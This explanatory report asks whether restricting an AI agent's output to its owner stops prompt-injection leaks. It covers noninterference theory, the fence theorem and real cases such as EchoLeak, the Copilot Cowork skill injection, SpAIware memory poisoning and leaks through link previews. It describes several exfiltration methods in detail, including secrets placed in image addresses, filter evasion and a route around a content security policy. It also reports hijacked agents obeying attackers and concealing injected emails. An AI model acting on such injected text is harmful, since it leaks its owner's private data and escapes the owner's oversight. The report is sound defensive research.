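# Can restricting an AI agent's output to its owner prevent prompt injection leaks?

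## The agent, its owner and the ways data can leave

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it search an inbox, open a web page, read a file or send a message. People use agents to sort email, book travel, write software and look things up. For most of this work, the agent needs access to private material and also has to read text written by strangers. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email or web page to make the agent collect the private material and send it out.

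One proposed remedy, *owner-only output*, leaves the model as it is but lets the agent send messages only to its owner, the person whose instructions it serves and whose private data it can read. The argument is that the attacker learns nothing if the agent sends them nothing, even if hidden instructions have completely taken over the model. This doesn't require the model to behave well, but it does require a complete account of what counts as sending, which is hard to give.

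### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The program puts the owner's request and a description of each tool in the model's *context*, the text from which the model works. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, for example to read the newest email or fetch a particular page. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a reply, which the program shows to the owner.

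In this design, anything that has entered the context can affect every later tool call, including its arguments, so an account number read at the second step can appear in a web address at the fifth. The model acts on the outside world only through the program, which carries out each call. This means a *runtime monitor*, which is ordinary trusted code outside the model, can allow or deny each call. Owner-only output is a rule for that monitor. A line in the prompt telling the model to write only to its owner would be much weaker, because the attacker's text enters the same context and the model may follow it instead.

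Some developers build agents more cautiously. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses "plan-then-execute" agents, in which a trusted planner uses the owner's request to fix the list of tool calls before any outside text comes in. But the model still handles steps such as summarising an email, and an instruction it picks up there can produce a call that wasn't in the plan.

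### Prompt injection

*Untrusted content* is text, images or files that someone other than the owner may have created. *Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in untrusted content that the model follows as if the owner had given them. Security writers often call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from hostile text typed straight into the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered into a web form runs as a database command.

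Programmers largely solved the database problem by passing commands and data separately, but language models offer no such separation. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the owner's request, the developer's rules and the attacker's email all end up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and that the model cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. Developers cannot simply train models to ignore instructions in what they read, because following plain-language instructions is what makes the models useful. For example, an owner who asks an agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's memo wants it to follow the memo's instructions. Training can make a model obey the wrong person less often, but it does not separate instructions from data.

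Successful prompt injection has become much rarer. OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rate for indirect injection was therefore 2.87%, or about one in 35.

Attack success rates vary widely, however, with the setting and the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down its test results by both. In a constrained coding environment, VentureBeat reported, the attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8%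 chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some set-ups presumably resist repeated attack while others fail early. Anthropic has since released newer Claude models, most recently those in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the February figures are better evidence of this pattern than of current success rates.

The pattern matters because attackers choose their own inputs. They can easily send another email, and one success may be enough. Some products advertise a 95% detection rate, which Willison calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. Test scores also become less meaningful as models improve on the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness evaluations, which is one reason OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for new weaknesses. According to Dongol, Nasr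 and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are reworked to suit the defence they face, to get past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules).

Model training still helps, since a failure rate of 3% is far better than one of 50%. But an owner whose agent holds bank details would want stronger protection, and engineers who want that usually start by assuming the worst about the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a prompt injection attack or the model's own mistake. On that assumption, safety has to come from limits on what the agent is able to do.

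### Three ingredients of data theft

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. If the agent lacks any one of these, the attacker can't complete the theft.

In a 2025 attack on coding assistants, a single connector supplied the private data, the untrusted content and a way to send data out. The connector gave the model access to both public and private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker opened an issue (a public bug report or request) in a public repository and used it to request information from a private one. When an agent acting for someone with access to both repositories handled the issue, it copied private material into a public place.

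Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes left the model as open to injected instructions as before. Owner-only output generalizes this approach by blocking every route in advance except the one to the owner, instead of blocking each route after someone finds it.

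Removing the third ingredient allows useful tasks that removing either of the others would prevent. An agent without private data cannot summarise an inbox, and neither can one that never reads untrusted content, because anyone can send an email. An agent that reports only to its owner can still read, search, compare, summarise and draft, but it does lose some useful work. The calendar assistant in Dongol's example, which answers meeting requests with the owner's free hours, could no longer send its answers, and an agent could not book flights, because booking requires sending information to the airline. The rule makes most sense for reading tasks, because it restricts them little.

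Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's related *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to do no more than two of three things within a session: [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

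Meta compares three designs for an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message with instructions to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A [BC] version reads mail only from trustworthy senders, so the instructions never reach the model. An [AC] version has no sensitive data to leak. An [AB] version can send new emails only to trusted recipients, unless a human has checked the draft. Owner-only output is close to the [AB] design, but the owner is the only trusted recipient, and the agent can't email anyone else even if a human has checked the draft.

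In another respect, the Rule of Two is broader than owner-only output. Its third property includes changing state, such as deleting files or making purchases, whereas owner-only output restricts only where information goes. An owner-only rule would not stop an injected email from making the agent delete Alice's inbox. Meta also treats web requests as communication. Its design for a travel assistant lets the agent visit addresses that trusted sources returned, but not ones it constructed itself. An owner-only rule that covered the email tool but not the browser would still let data leave through web requests.

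### Alice and the email

This report uses one example throughout, adapted from Dongol. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent already holds her bank account number, which it looked up before opening the message. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number written into the page's address.

Without protection, the attack succeeds. The program adds the email to the context, which then contains Alice's request, her account number and the attacker's instruction. The model uses these to produce a call to the web tool, and the program carries it out. The attacker's server records the requested address, which includes the account number, even if the page doesn't exist. The model then writes a good summary, and Alice reads it with no sign on her screen that anything went wrong.

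A restriction suits this case because Alice's task never required a web request. If a monitor denies the agent the web tool, she still gets the summary.

The account number is the *secret* here, meaning any private data that the agent can reach and the attacker should not learn. *Confidentiality* means that secrets do not reach the attacker, so leaking the account number violates it. In the same run, the attacker's text might also lead the model to write a false or harmful summary, such as one that invents a warning from Alice's bank. That would violate *integrity*, which means that the attacker's content does not steer what should be trusted.

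Either harm can occur without the other. In the run above, the secret leaks but the summary is accurate. With the web tool blocked, the secret may be safe but the summary false. Owner-only output addresses confidentiality but does not directly protect integrity, since the rule lets the summary through. Meta acknowledges that its own rule also does not protect against misinformation in the agent's response. A false summary may still cause a leak by persuading Alice to hand over the number herself.

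### The question, and the exits

Suppose the attacker writes the email and the monitor passes the agent's messages only to Alice. The question is whether anything the attacker observes can differ between two runs of the agent with the same request and email but different account numbers. If nothing can differ, for any email and any pair of account numbers, the attacker learns nothing about the number. This property is called noninterference in information flow theory.

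The *attacker's view* is everything the attacker can observe of a run. Dongol distinguishes three levels of it. At the first, the attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it. At the second, it also sees when each step happens, as someone timing the agent's replies would. At the third, it sees which requests the monitor refuses, perhaps through an error message or a log. A rule that holds against an attacker at the first level may fail against one at the second or third.

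A place where data leaves the agent is a *sink*. An email to a stranger is the obvious one, but Willison's point is that the possible routes are almost limitless, and a rule about recipients handles some of them much better than others:

- Emails, chat messages, comments and posts to anyone but the owner. The rule forbids these outright.
- Files, calendar entries and documents that other people can open. The agent sends no message when it writes to a shared folder, yet the data has left all the same.
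- Web requests, including searches and page fetches, where the address itself can carry the secret.
- The owner's chat window. A reply may contain an image that Alice's device loads from an outside server when it displays the message, or a link that carries data when she clicks it. Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts outside an approved list as public channels for this reason.
- Timing, message size and refusals, which can vary with the secret even when no message reaches the attacker.
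- Alice herself, if a misleading summary induces her to pass the number on.
- Releases that Alice has approved, where the attacker may influence what goes out under her approval.

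## What owner-only output guarantees

Owner-only output is a rule about who receives messages. Alice cares whether the attacker can learn her account number, and a system can follow the rule and still leak it. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, warns that designers can satisfy the letter of an access rule with a system that is obviously insecure. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, gives the example of an error message that denies a user access, which can itself carry information. The guarantee therefore has to be about what the attacker sees, and a separate argument has to show that the rule provides it.

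### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard definition of *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They model a system as a machine with a state and a set of users who enter commands. One function gives the next state after each command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. A run is a list of commands, each marked with the user who entered it. One group of users is noninterfering with a second group if deleting the first group's commands from any possible run, however unlikely, never changes what anyone in the second group sees.

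The comparison of two runs from Alice's example follows from this. If two lists differ only in the first group's commands, deleting those commands leaves the same shorter list. The second group sees what it would have seen after the shorter list, so it sees the same thing in both runs.

For Alice, the first group supplies the private data and the second is the attacker. Write V(s, m) for the attacker's view when the secret is s and the attacker's email is m. Noninterference then requires

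V(s, m) = V(s′, m) for every email m and every pair of secrets s and s′.

Both sides of the comparison use the same email. What the attacker sees may depend on the email, for instance because a misaddressed one bounces, as long as it doesn't depend on the account number.

Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it is noninterfering with everyone outside it, because its members can see without being seen. A group is isolated if outsiders are also noninterfering with it. Owner-only output aims to make Alice and her agent invisible. It doesn't isolate them, since strangers' emails still affect the summary.

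### When the model is random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can differ by chance. For such a model, noninterference compares probabilities:

P(V = v | s, m) = P(V = v | s′, m) for every possible view v.

Comparing only which views are possible is too weak, because differences in their probabilities can also leak information. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent post "yes" or "no" in public. The agent posts "yes" 90% of the time if the account number is even and 10% of the time if it is odd. Both answers are possible in both cases, but the attacker learns a lot from one post and could determine whether the number is even or odd with a few more emails.

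Randomness can also hide a secret, but only if the attacker can't predict it. Millen describes a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that switches state whenever any of its three users enters a command. One user watches the state to find out whether a second user entered an odd or even number of commands. The watcher learns nothing if the third user's count is equally likely to be odd or even, but learns the answer, one full bit, if they know that count. Millen calls noninterference "pessimistic" because it assumes that the attacker may know or control all the other inputs. That assumption seems right for prompt injection, since the attacker writes the email.

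Researchers have worked on probabilistic versions for decades. Gray (1992) defined information flow security in two ways for a general probabilistic model of computer systems. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a version for language-model agents. It covers every program in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for the purpose, including agents that write and run their own code.

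Their version allows secrets to affect whether a run ever finishes, but it limits the possible leak. For two secret values, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all finished outcomes is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. If an agent hangs in 2% of runs with one account number and 4% with another, the limit is 3 percentage points. For programs that always finish, the two outcome distributions must be equal.

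### Reader labels

Noninterference describes the goal, but a monitor needs a check it can make at each tool call. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), each piece of data has a label that lists everyone allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

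A sink has readers too, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. Data may enter a sink only if every reader of the sink is allowed to read the data. The monitor checks that R ⊆ L, where R is the set of people who read the sink and L is the set of permitted readers on the data's label.

In Alice's example, the account number has the label {Alice}. The attacker wrote the email and Alice received it, so its label is {Alice, attacker}. Anything the model produces from both has the label {Alice}. The monitor can pass it to Alice but must refuse to send it to the attacker, who isn't in that label.

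A sink that only Alice reads always passes this test for data she is allowed to read. Each piece of data that went into the message has Alice on its list, so she is also on the combined list. Since she is the sink's only reader, the test passes. This holds however many pieces the model mixed together, even if injected text told it to mix them.

Owner-only output is easy to enforce because the monitor can ignore labels and check only the recipient, without working out which parts of the context influenced which words of the reply. Costa and colleagues also exempt the reply to the user by default, and check their policies just before tool calls. The reader rule limits the damage an injection can do but, as they observe, it doesn't stop the injection itself, since untrusted text can still influence the tool call.

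Costa and colleagues don't try to enforce full noninterference. They argue that for agents in general, this would essentially mean banning every call with publicly visible effects after any call that may have read something secret. Owner-only output extends that ban to the whole run, so it is much stricter than their rule, which would let Alice's agent email a public timetable to a stranger.

### Data the owner may not read

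The argument about Alice's sink fails if the agent can reach data that she has no right to see. Suppose her employer runs one agent for the whole office, with access to everyone's personnel file. Bob's salary has the label {Bob, payroll}. If Alice asks for it, the monitor lets the answer through because the recipient is the owner. The reader rule would have stopped it because Alice isn't on the label.

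*AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, includes a test in which the model's context contains a secret belonging to a tenant, one of several customers who share a system, and the requester has no right to that tenant's data. Restricting output to the requester doesn't protect the secret from them.

The simplest fix is to run the agent with Alice's own permissions, so that Bob's salary never enters the context. If the agent needs wider access, the monitor must also check labels on replies, which requires a way to track labels through the model and makes owner-only output much less simple. Mixing data can also produce text that nobody is allowed to read. For example, if a text is computed from one file that only Alice may read and another that only Bob may read, its list of permitted readers is empty, so the agent can't show it to either of them.

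### Why a constant view reveals nothing

Suppose that, for each email m, the attacker sees the same thing whatever the secret is. Call this fixed view c(m). It may be empty, or it may be something harmless such as a mail server's automatic receipt. The probability of seeing c(m) is then 1 for every possible secret. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's updated belief that the secret is s equals

P(s | m) × P(c(m) | s, m) / P(c(m) | m) = P(s | m) × 1 / 1 = P(s | m).

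The attacker's beliefs about the secret are the same after the run as before. If the attacker's view is random but has the same distribution for every secret, the two probabilities in the fraction are still equal and cancel.

The *mutual information* between the secret and the view measures how many bits of uncertainty about the secret the view removes on average. Here it is zero, and so is the channel's *capacity*, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce.

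Millen proved the general result that if one user is noninterfering with another, the mutual information between the first user's inputs and what the second user sees is zero. The proof requires the first user's inputs to be independent of everyone else's. An attacker might, for example, already have half of Alice's account number from an old breach and write those digits in the email. If the email bounces, the attacker sees digits that correlate with the secret, although the agent revealed nothing. Millen sets such correlations aside because they come from the inputs and obscure what the system contributes. The calculation above avoids the problem by holding the email fixed.

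This proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The model may follow every injected instruction, encode the account number in clever ways or be under the attacker's full control. If none of its output affects what the attacker sees, the attacker's view stays the same. Owner-only output can therefore offer more than a low attack success rate, because a better attack on the model doesn't weaken the argument. Similarly, Garby and colleagues' theorems on generated code assume nothing about what program the model's response turns into.

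The guarantee assumes that the attacker's view is constant. Whether it is depends on how mail servers, browsers, error logs, clocks and Alice behave, and the proof doesn't help check this.

### What has to hold for the view to be constant

Rushby restates a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that replaces a claim about whole runs with conditions on single steps, which are easier to check. The main condition is that no step by the protected side may change what the observer sees. The others ensure that states that look alike to the observer still look alike as the run continues. For an agent, this suggests checking the loop one operation at a time.

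The program begins by sending Alice's context to the model. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't observe these queries or the responses, which means trusting the company that runs the model. Every later tool call has to pass through the monitor. Dongol notes that this requirement isn't met if the agent runs a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

Next, the attacker must not be able to observe what the agent reads. Opening an email already on Alice's machine is usually private, but loading a web page sends a request to the page's server. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) therefore counts pages fetched from the attacker's server as part of what the attacker sees. In one of Dongol's examples, the attacker runs two web pages, and an injected program reads the first if the secret is 0 and the second otherwise. The agent sends no message and puts no secret in the address,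 yet the server's log shows which page it read, and therefore whether the secret is 0. A rule that classes web pages as input and checks only output would miss this leak. Dongol's remedy is to refuse reads from the attacker's sources once any untrusted content has come in.

The monitor's refusals must stay hidden too. In Dongol's example, the owner's private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal logging tool. The attacker can't see the tool but can inject an instruction to use it, and the monitor allows the call only if the setting is on. If an error message or public log shows which tool the monitor refused, the attacker learns the setting. Timing raises the same problem, because even a failed call takes time and can delay something the attacker does see. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model.

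Displaying the reply to Alice must not contact anyone else. If the chat window loads outside images, the servers that host them count as readers too. If the monitor's list of readers for that window includes only Alice, the list is wrong, and the check does not guarantee that the data reaches only her.

The guarantee also depends on Alice not passing the secret on herself. Goguen and Meseguer assume that all the information the system gives its users goes through the output function. They acknowledge that users can presumably also learn things outside the system, but don't describe how. They also don't assume that if information may go from A to B and from B to C, it may go directly from A to C. Rushby's example is a trusted "downgrader" that may pass top-secret material to a lower level, although no direct route exists. With owner-only output, Alice is in the downgrader's position, whether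 or not she knows it, because the rule closes the direct route from the agent to the attacker but not the route through her.

The last condition is that data the agent saves must never reach a later session whose output is less restricted. If the agent writes the account number into a notes file on Monday, and on Tuesday Alice starts a session that can read the file and email strangers, the account number can still leak.

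Saved instructions are just as dangerous. In SpAIware, an attack that the researcher Johann Rehberger published in 2024, a document or web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into every later conversation, and each answer then included an image whose address carried the user's messages to the attacker. Dongol models a monitor that blocks image loading after the agent reads a web page but allows it again in each new session. The agent loads its memory at the start of the session, while images are still allowed, so the attack succeeds. It fails if the monitor also treats memory as untrusted content.

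### The leaky and the fenced summariser

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, formalizes the reasoning for plan-then-execute agents, in which a hijacked model may still depart from the fixed plan. The theorems and example verdicts are proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each logical step.

Alice's example corresponds to an agent that Dongol calls the Leaky Summariser. Its plan has three commands: read the account number, read the email and compute the summary. The agent has two tools, Inbox for reading mail and Fetch for requesting web pages, although the plan never uses Fetch. The Fenced Summariser differs only in having a *fence*, a rule that makes the monitor withdraw certain tools when the agent reads untrusted content.

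| Step | Leaky Summariser | Fenced Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the account number | Reads the account number |
| 2 | Reads the email and keeps both tools | Reads the email, and the monitor withdraws Fetch |
| 3 | The model obeys the email and requests Fetch with the account number; the monitor allows it | The model makes the same request; the monitor denies it |
| 4 | Computes the summary | Computes the summary |

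Comparing two runs with the same email but different account numbers, say 1111 and 2222, proves that the first agent leaks. The attacker's server receives a request containing 1111 in one run and 2222 in the other. The attacker's views differ, so noninterference fails. Each proof of a leak in PlanTERS contains a test of this kind, with two secrets, one attacker input and an observation that distinguishes the secrets. A developer could run the same test on a real system.

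The server receives nothing from the second agent in either run, although the model still tries to send the number.

### The fence theorem

Dongol's *fence theorem* generalises the second agent. Suppose the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read. Then injected instructions add no leaks beyond those the same plan would have with a model that ignored those instructions. This holds for every plan and for every way the model might interpret untrusted text as a call to one of the withdrawn tools.

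The proof matches each run of the hijacked agent with a run of an obedient one. The model can make an injected call only after untrusted content has entered its context, and by then the monitor is already refusing all such calls. Each attempt therefore only uses up a step, and removing these attempts leaves the run of the obedient agent. The refusals must also leave the monitor's state unchanged. If the monitor counted failed attempts towards a limit, an injected instruction could use up the limit and block a planned message.

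The requirement never to restore the tools matters for agents that run all day. Dongol describes a loop in which an agent reads a private daily report and then an email. The agent regains its Send tool when it reads a new report and loses it when it reads an email. On the second day, it regains Send while the first day's email is still in the model's context. The model obeys that email and sends the new report to the attacker. Dongol's solution is to start a fresh session before restoring any tools, which clears the attacker's text from the context. For loops that never end, the theorem also requires that the model eventually return to the plan, because a model that obeyed injected instructions forever would never reach the next step.

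The list of withdrawn tools has to be complete. A malicious server can hide an instruction in a tool's description, which the model reads at the start of the session. That instruction can direct the model to send Alice's mail to the attacker through her own trusted mail server, so withdrawing only the malicious server's tools isn't enough.

A fence can also stop an agent from doing its job, and the theorem doesn't measure this. An agent that must send a reply after reading an email can't do so if the monitor has withdrawn Send. The obedient agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same ability, so comparing the two agents shows no difference. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call passes the test trivially, and developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

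### Where to put the fence

In a variation, the plan itself decides when to withdraw Send by calling a command named Lock. Dongol compares three positions for it:

- Late fence: read the email, read the secret, then lock. The model can obey the email after reading the secret and before the lock, and send the secret out.
- Middle fence: read the email, lock, then read the secret. The new secret is safe, but the model can still send anything that was in its memory at the start, such as data from an earlier session.
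- Early fence: lock, then read the email. At no point does the agent hold both the attacker's text and the Send tool.

Only the early fence is safe however the model responds to an injected instruction that makes a single call. In Alice's case, the agent looks up the account number before it opens the email, so any fence placed after the email is too late.

A prompt injection brings its own leaking call, which the model can make at any moment after reading the text, so waiting to lock until just before the agent touches something secret may be too late. That timing does work against a related problem in processors, which sometimes run instructions ahead of time on a guess and can leak data by doing so. There, the leaking instruction is already in the program, so a programmer can put a barrier directly in front of it.

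With owner-only output, the developer doesn't have to decide where to place a fence, because the agent never has outward tools. A fence is more flexible, since Alice's agent could book a train using trusted details, lock its outward tools, and then read her mail. But the developer has to get the order right in every plan.

### What the fence theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that an injected instruction produces one tool call and that the call's result isn't saved. Dongol shows that the guarantee can fail when an instruction amounts to a small program. Suppose the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. A fence withdraws Fetch but leaves Send, which the plan needs. The injected program overwrites the stored email text with the secret without making any calls, and the plan's own Send call then delivers the secret to the email's author. If the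 agent runs such programs in a sandbox and discards their changes, the guarantee holds again, provided that the fence also blocks the programs' reads.

The theorem also assumes that the schedule on which the model obeys injected instructions is fixed in advance. The secret may affect what an injected call contains, but not whether the model decides to make it. A real model could break this assumption, for example by attempting a forbidden call only if the account number is odd. Randomness alone is not a problem, because Dongol compares two runs that share the same random choices.

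The theorem doesn't cover side channels. It assumes that the attacker sees only the contents and order of the calls that reach it. A version for an attacker who also sees the timing of those calls also requires that secrets don't affect which steps the plan takes. The theorem also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request. For example, an attacker who ran a search engine would see the agent's query before choosing the results.

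The fence theorem's largest exclusion is the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses every call. Many agents in use work this way. They have no fixed plan, so there is no obedient agent to compare them with.

The argument from a constant view, in which the attacker sees the same thing whatever the secret is, still applies. It requires no plan, schedule or limit on the number of injected calls. For example, a model might attempt a forbidden call only if the account number is odd. If the agent has no visible output, and refusals and timing are hidden, the attempt changes nothing that the attacker can observe. If the agent also sends the attacker a routine message later, the failed attempt may delay that message by a step, letting an attacker with a clock learn whether the number is odd. The fence theorem needs its extra assumptions because it also covers agents that still take actions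 the attacker can see.

### Plans that make no visible call

The fence theorem gives full noninterference for a plan like Alice's, which makes no call that the attacker can see. Suppose an injected email let the attacker distinguish account number 1111 from 2222. By the theorem, some email would also let the attacker distinguish them when the model ignores injected instructions. But the agent then only follows the plan, which shows the attacker nothing, whatever the email says. So no injected email can let the attacker distinguish these two numbers, or any other pair.

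Dongol derives this from a more general result about how much a plan discloses. If the plan run by an obedient model reveals at most a certain fact about the secrets, such as Alice's free hours on Tuesday, then a hijacked agent that meets the theorem's conditions also reveals at most that fact. If the plan makes no visible calls, it reveals nothing, and neither does the hijacked agent. The Fenced Summariser is therefore noninterfering for an attacker who sees only the contents and order of calls.

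## Messages to the owner that contact other servers

A message sent only to Alice can still leak her account number to the attacker, because the software that displays it may contact other computers. Restricting output to the owner prevents leaks only if displaying a message contacts nobody else. Several widely used products have not met this condition.

### How displaying a message sends data

An image in an email or chat reply is often just a web address. When Alice opens the message, her browser or mail program requests the picture from the server at that address. The request includes the address, so whoever runs the server can read any information in the address.

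The first part of a web address identifies the server, and the rest can contain almost any text. An attacker can inject an instruction for the model to add an image from the attacker's server and put Alice's account number at the end of the image's address. Alice's own software then sends the number to that server when it tries to load the image. If the image doesn't exist, Alice may see a broken-image icon.

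The request changes with the account number, so noninterference fails. Even an image with a fixed address can leak one bit. If the model includes the image only when the account number is odd, the attacker can tell whether the number is odd by checking whether a request arrives.

The monitor's reader check passes such a message because it counts Alice as the only reader. But the message reaches her through a display path, which is all the software that handles it between the agent and Alice, including the chat company's servers, her browser and the mail program on her phone. If any of this software sends a request that depends on the message, whoever receives the request is a reader too. "Owner-only" therefore has to apply to the whole display path as well as the address field.

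### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works with a person's Microsoft 365 emails, chats and files, using that person's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. In May 2026, the security company PromptArmor reported that Cowork sent messages to the active user immediately, without approval, and that users had no setting to change this. This exception assumes, as owner-only output does, that a message to the owner is safe.

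PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how an attacker could exploit these messages. The attack used a *skill*, a file of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. The user had uploaded a skill in which five of the 81 lines were an injection. When the user asked Cowork to review the week's work, it loaded the skill and read the injection, which described a supposed service that could create document previews for the review.

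The agent then collected a pre-authenticated download link for each file. Anyone who has such a link can download the file. The agent put these links into the addresses of images on the attacker's site and sent the user a Teams message containing the images. When the user opened the message, the image requests carried the download links to the attacker.

The user had little chance to stop this. Cowork's task record listed the Teams message but never showed its malicious content, even if the user clicked on the entry. Opening the message in Teams would reveal more, but it would also trigger the leak.

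The download links also leaked far more data than the image addresses could hold. An eight-digit account number, which holds about 27 bits, fits easily into an address. A long financial report is too big, but an address can hold a link to it. Limiting the length of image addresses would therefore do little to limit what an attacker can steal.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but this is a small sample. An attack with a 55% success rate would also succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose automatically between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then confirmed that the same injection worked with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents, including every document from that week's Cowork sessions.

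An injection is easier to hide in a skill than in an email, because the agent is meant to follow a skill's instructions. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how often an email would hijack these models. They are better evidence about leaks through the display path, which would happen the same way wherever the injected instructions came from.

PromptArmor published the attack as a risk in the product's design, not a specific bug, and reported no response from Microsoft or change in the behaviour. Microsoft did fix a separate flaw that let code in Cowork's sandbox, an isolated workspace, contact outside servers. PromptArmor reported that flaw to Microsoft on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the fix on August 19, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. The write-up mentions no change to the messages Cowork sends its user, so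 it is unclear whether the original attack still works.

Administrators can reduce the damage by blocking downloads from sensitive sites, as PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends. Cowork can then read files on those sites but can't get download links for them. The setting also prevents employees from downloading, printing or syncing the files. It doesn't stop the image requests, so an injected instruction could still make the agent copy text from a file into an image address.

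### EchoLeak

An earlier attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which already came close to following an owner-only rule. Copilot answered employees' questions using their work emails, chats and files, and its answers went to the employee who had asked. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that outsiders couldn't use it and that it couldn't send emails on its own. But researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could steal data from it by sending an employee a single email.

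Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The email evaded Microsoft's prompt injection filter by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. It also covered many common workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asked a question. Its instructions were to put the most sensitive information in the context into a web address and not to mention the email.

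In the first version of the attack, Copilot's answer contained a link that sent the data out when the employee clicked it. Copilot had a filter to remove outside links, but the filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot used to format its answers.

The researchers then replaced the link with an image so that the employee wouldn't have to click. The image got past the filter in the same way, but the browser blocked it. Copilot's web page had a *content security policy*, which lists the domains the browser may load images from, and the attacker's domain wasn't on the list.

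To get around the policy, the researchers looked for a service on an allowed domain that would fetch any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams did not require this. The browser sent its image request to Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret.

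Ravia writes that no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found further problems in May, and that the process took five months. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers before Aim published its findings in June, and confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

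### Leaks with and without a click

Security researchers call the image version of EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything from the attacker. Alice only has to do something she would do anyway, such as ask Copilot a question or, in the Cowork attack, open a message from her own agent. She can't benefit from an agent without reading its messages.

Alice might not click an ordinary link, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't prevent it, especially if the attacker can try repeatedly. If she had an independent 5% chance of clicking each link, 20 messages with one link each would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one click. Noninterference would fail even if she rarely clicked, because the definition covers every possible run.

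Link previews can leak data without the owner clicking a link. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord fetch the pages linked in a message to show their titles and pictures. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) passed on a warning from Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind SpAIware, that a hijacked chatbot could use this feature to leak private data.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a link preview makes the same type of network request as a click. OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, was vulnerable with its default settings for Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents) as affected.

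PromptArmor set up a public test site and recorded which programs fetched previews, including Slack's and Telegram's own preview bots. When the messaging company's server makes the request, the data can leave before Alice looks at her phone, and blocking images on her device doesn't help.

Developers can turn previews off. OpenClaw has a setting for this on Telegram, and an app that posts to Slack can include an instruction not to preview its links. The link remains in the message, so the data can still leak if Alice clicks it.

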